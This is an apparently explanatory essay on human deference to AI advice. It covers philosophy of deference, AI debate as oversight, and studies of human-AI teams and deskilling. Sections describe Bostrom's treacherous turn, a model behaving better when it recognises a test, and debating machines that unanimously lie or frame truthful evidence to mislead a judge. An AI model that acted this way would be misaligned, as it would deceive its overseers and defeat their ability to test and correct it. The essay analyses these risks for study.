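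Lange argues that three familiar objections to preemptionism are more serious for machines. An authority may lack information that the layperson has, and a machine's impressive record encourages people to assume it has already taken everything into account. People can also become attached to a bad authority. This is harder to notice with a machine, because it shows none of the hesitation or incoherence that might expose a poor human expert, and it may influence what people read. Finally, someone who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained verdict is left with no reasons. The last two objections apply more to a program that only labels scans than to a language model that can express doubt and explain itself, though its explanation may not match what produced the answer.

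Lange prefers what he calls a total evidence view, on which a machine's output is one weighty reason among the others a person has. In practice, he says, she should defer to a system that has earned the status of an authority unless

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself,
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable person or machine disagrees, or
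- she has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This rule is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. The doctor in the example is less reliable than the machine and may have no information that it lacks, in which case none of the four exceptions applies and she simply defers. Yet her disagreement should lower her confidence.

The last exception is Meehl's case of the professor with the broken leg. People seem to use this exception too freely, as most of the bail judges did when they overrode an algorithm. Anyone who follows Lange's rule should therefore record the exceptions she makes as well as the machine's mistakes. Lange accepts that few current systems would count as authorities. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close, if they have passed rigorous clinical trials and doctors have a way to question odd results.

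Some philosophers worry about deferring even to a perfectly reliable and benevolent machine. In Aristotle's view, making good practical judgements is part of living well, and people learn to make them only through practice. A principle of "epistemic heed" is meant to preserve this practice without giving up the machine's accuracy. Under this principle, people would first reach their own judgement, then study the machine's opinion and reasoning, compare the two and decide. They would usually follow the machine where it was clearly superior.

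The proposal is attractive for someone choosing a career, since she will live with her own mistakes. It is less attractive for a surgeon, because her patient would suffer from the mistakes she made while learning. It is also hard to carry out when nobody can follow the machine's reasoning, which is when deference matters most. A person can then compare little besides conclusions.

### Danaher's objection

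Track records are useful only if past conduct is evidence of future conduct. Bostrom argued that it may not be for very capable machines. A machine with unfriendly goals might behave well while it was weak or being tested, so that people would release it, and pursue its real goals only once nobody could stop it. He called this the treacherous turn.

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher compared Bostrom's reasoning to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Atheists argue that some suffering seems to serve no greater good and so probably serves none, and that a good and all-powerful God would not allow such suffering. Sceptical theists reply that people understand too little to infer that suffering is pointless just because it seems so. Their critics object that, by the same reasoning, someone who found a badly injured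 child in a wood would have no idea whether helping her might prevent some greater good.

Danaher sees a similar danger in the treacherous turn. If a machine's good behaviour can always be part of a plan too deep for us to understand, no amount of testing should reassure anyone. Since the machine might also hide its abilities, even a self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson might already have turned. Danaher describes two responses without choosing between them. People could call this absurd and go back to cautious testing, just as they ignore Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. Or they could take it seriously, in which case he thinks they should shut down AI research altogether.

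People need a specific reason to doubt a machine's record of good conduct, and sometimes they have one. A machine might behave well to win trust if it could recognise a test and would benefit from passing it. Its record would then still rule out some faults, but not others.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 90% chance that a machine is sound, a 9% chance that it has a fault that shows up in 1% of tests, and a 1% chance that it is a patient deceiver that will pass every test. The machine then passes 1,000 tests. The chance of the ordinary fault falls below one in 100,000, while the chance of deception rises slightly, to 1.1%. To reduce that figure, the tester needs evidence that would differ between a sound machine and a deceiver. She might use tests that the machine can't tell from real work, inspect its internal workings, or study whether its training would have produced a motive to deceive.

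Bostrom suggests that a clever enough machine could disguise its thinking too. If so, a clean record should reassure us much less about a superintelligence than about a weaker system. But we have no reason to think Watson capable of this, so the argument gives us no reason to suspect it. Schoen and colleagues found that o3 behaved better when it recognised a test, which supports a limited form of the worry. However, they could detect this bias, so good conduct is not always inscrutable.

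### Can a system be accurate, trusted and as good as a human?

A theorem from 2025 seems to set a more basic limit on trust. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

- It is accurate, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- It is trusted, meaning that some group of people assume that it is accurate.
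- It reasons at human level, meaning that whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The proof adapts Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing's work on the limits of proof and computation. In the simplest case, a system called A judges whether computer programs will eventually stop. A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question.

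1. Write a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A's answer is that G will stop, G runs for ever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once.
2. If A answered that G will stop, it would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer.
3. So A gives some other answer, and G stops.
4. People who assume that A is accurate can follow these steps and prove that G stops. A itself can never give that answer.

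Panigrahy and Sharan obtain similar results for planning. For any accurate and trusted system of the kind they consider, there is a planning problem on which the system must answer "don't know", although people can prove in a few lines that the problem has no solution. The limit remains even if the system reports probabilities that need only be within 25 percentage points of the truth. In that case, there is a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time, but on which the system always declines to answer.

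None of this is a reason to doubt the answers that an accurate system does give. The theorem also doesn't show that people reason better than machines, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they did not aim to show that. People have the same kind of limitation. Anna can't truthfully assert the sentence "Anna will never assert this sentence", although her friends can see that it is true if she never does. The proof that G stops also assumes that A can be trusted, and if it can't, the conclusion may be false.

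The definition of human-level reasoning is also so strict that a system that beat people at everything except one puzzle about itself would not meet it. Designers could build a new system that handles that puzzle, but it would face another of the same kind. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their result as a worst case, though they speculate that general-purpose systems might encounter problems that refer to the system's own output. The traveller's choice between two roads is not such a problem, so the theorem gives her no reason to avoid her route program.

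### Can debate bring out the truth?

A person who can't check a whole argument may still be able to check one step of it. This is the idea behind AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems defend different answers in front of a human judge. If one relies on a thousand-step calculation that contains an error, the other can point to the wrong step, and the judge needs to check only that step. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* explains that, in theory, with enough rounds, a judge who can solve only fairly easy problems could certify answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly only after an enormous amount of time.

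The theory leaves open whether the debaters would want to help. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, analyses this as a game. The main result rests on these assumptions:

- There are two possible answers. Every machine knows the right one, and the human doesn't.
- The machines choose their answers in turn, and each sees the earlier choices. If they all agree, the human has to accept their answer. Otherwise they present evidence over many rounds.
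- The human adds up the evidence without allowing for the fact that each machine selected what to show.
- Each machine mainly wants the human to choose it. If several machines gave the winning answer, the human picks one of them at random. The machines also care very slightly about whether the human is right.
- Each machine correctly foresees how the later ones will respond.

Suppose the truth is slightly easier to argue for, and the machines slightly prefer the human to be wrong. If two machines disagree, the one telling the truth wins, because each side has one advocate and the truth has slightly better evidence. The second machine therefore does best by giving the right answer, whatever the first has said. The first machine can predict this, so both tell the truth.

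With three machines, the majority wins. If the first two disagree, the third decides the outcome. It will share its victory with one other machine whichever side it joins, so its slight preference for human error leads it to give the wrong answer. The others foresee this, and all three lie. Sornwanee proves that in larger groups too, even numbers of machines tell the truth and odd numbers lie. If the truth is slightly harder to argue for and the machines slightly prefer the human to be right, the pattern reverses, and a pair of machines will both lie.

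The proof shows that the outcome depends on which answer is easier to argue for when the number of machines is even, and on what the machines slightly prefer when it is odd. A designer who knows neither can't tell how many machines to use. The human can't tell from the result either, because the machines agree unanimously in all these cases and no debate takes place. Real systems won't foresee each other's choices perfectly, and a wiser judge would allow for selected evidence, so the exact pattern may not appear in practice. But the model shows that agreement among several well-informed machines need not be evidence that they are right.

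Debaters can also mislead without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate may verify the right claim while one side frames truthful evidence to influence how the judge interprets it. Debaters trained to persuade may also put persuasion ahead of truth, a risk that *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls "debate hacking".

Experiments with people give debate modest support. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments before non-expert human judges. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two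 answers. A single adviser arguing for one answer made no significant difference. Groups of judges who combined their answers by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate had mixed results when weaker AI models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that chance might explain. Whether debate would work with much more capable debaters is uncertain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which debate was the most successful of four kinds of oversight, but all four succeeded less often as the system being overseen became stronger.

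### How well do people use machine advice?

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. They compared people working with a machine against people alone, and against whichever did better alone, the people or the machine. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they repeated the comparison with generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. Both studies measure differences in standard deviations, so a difference of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

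| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Machine advice helps people, but the combination usually does worse than letting the better party decide alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 data, working together beat people alone by 0.46 where people outperformed the machine, but adding people reduced performance by 0.54 where the machine was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. Human judgement also made the best model's forecasts worse in the study of Kickstarter ventures.

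Results vary a lot around these averages. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 study found no overall gain or loss in experiments from 2022 and 2023. Only 171 of the 1,955 newer results included a test of the AI alone, and AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the new analysis, with small checks by the researchers. Comparing a team with the better of two measured scores also makes the team look slightly worse than it is, because the better score tends to be an overestimate, as in the optimizer's curse.

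To improve on a machine that is usually right, a person has to be good at spotting its mistakes. If there are two options and both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding the machine helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time overall, its error rate in those cases must be more than five times as high.

People often miss even frequent mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

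Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call cognitive surrender in three reasoning experiments, described in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Participants accepted a chatbot's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, which quotes a report by Ars Technica. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that having the chatbot made people more confident in their answers even when its advice was wrong.

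These experiments exaggerate how much harm reliance does in ordinary use, because the researchers made the advice wrong far more often than a good system would be. Someone who always follows an adviser that is right 99% of the time will repeat all its mistakes, but that may still be her best choice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a field trial, also found less deference than the laboratory studies did. Doctors who had a chatbot's assessment wrote notes almost indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't, so the first group probably hadn't copied its conclusions.

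People also often make the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 did well alone. The doctors evidently failed to use much of what it offered.

People rely on machines less wisely when answers are harder to check independently. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they are more likely to defer to the machine in such cases. Explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong answer. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), they prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. For example, pointing to the shadow on a scan may make a diagnosis easier to check than a page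 of plausible reasoning would.

A simpler remedy may be to have people and machines do different parts of a task instead of both judging the same thing. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams organised this way did better, but the experiments differed in other ways too, so dividing the work may not have been the cause.

### Does reliance weaken the ability to check?

A person who relies on a machine gets less practice at the task and may become worse at noticing the machine's mistakes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved fraction problems, some with AI help for the first 12 and then without it. Those given help solved more problems than the control group while they had it, but solved fewer and gave up more often once it was removed. A second experiment addressed the possibility that some participants in the first could not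 do fractions and had relied on the AI for their answers.

Other studies with weaker designs found similar results. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. But the participants chose whether to ask, and the weaker ones may have been more likely to. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 novice programmers in which those with AI help understood the code less well, were worse at finding errors in it, and did not save significant time.

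The evidence on experienced professionals is thinner. *Brainrot* also discusses a study of colonoscopies in which doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had begun using it routinely. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

Better machines could make the problem worse by giving people less reason to pay attention. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI were less careful in reading applications and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. A hospital that wants its doctors to catch a machine's rare mistakes may therefore have to make the doctors work without it some of the time and accept somewhat worse decisions in those cases.
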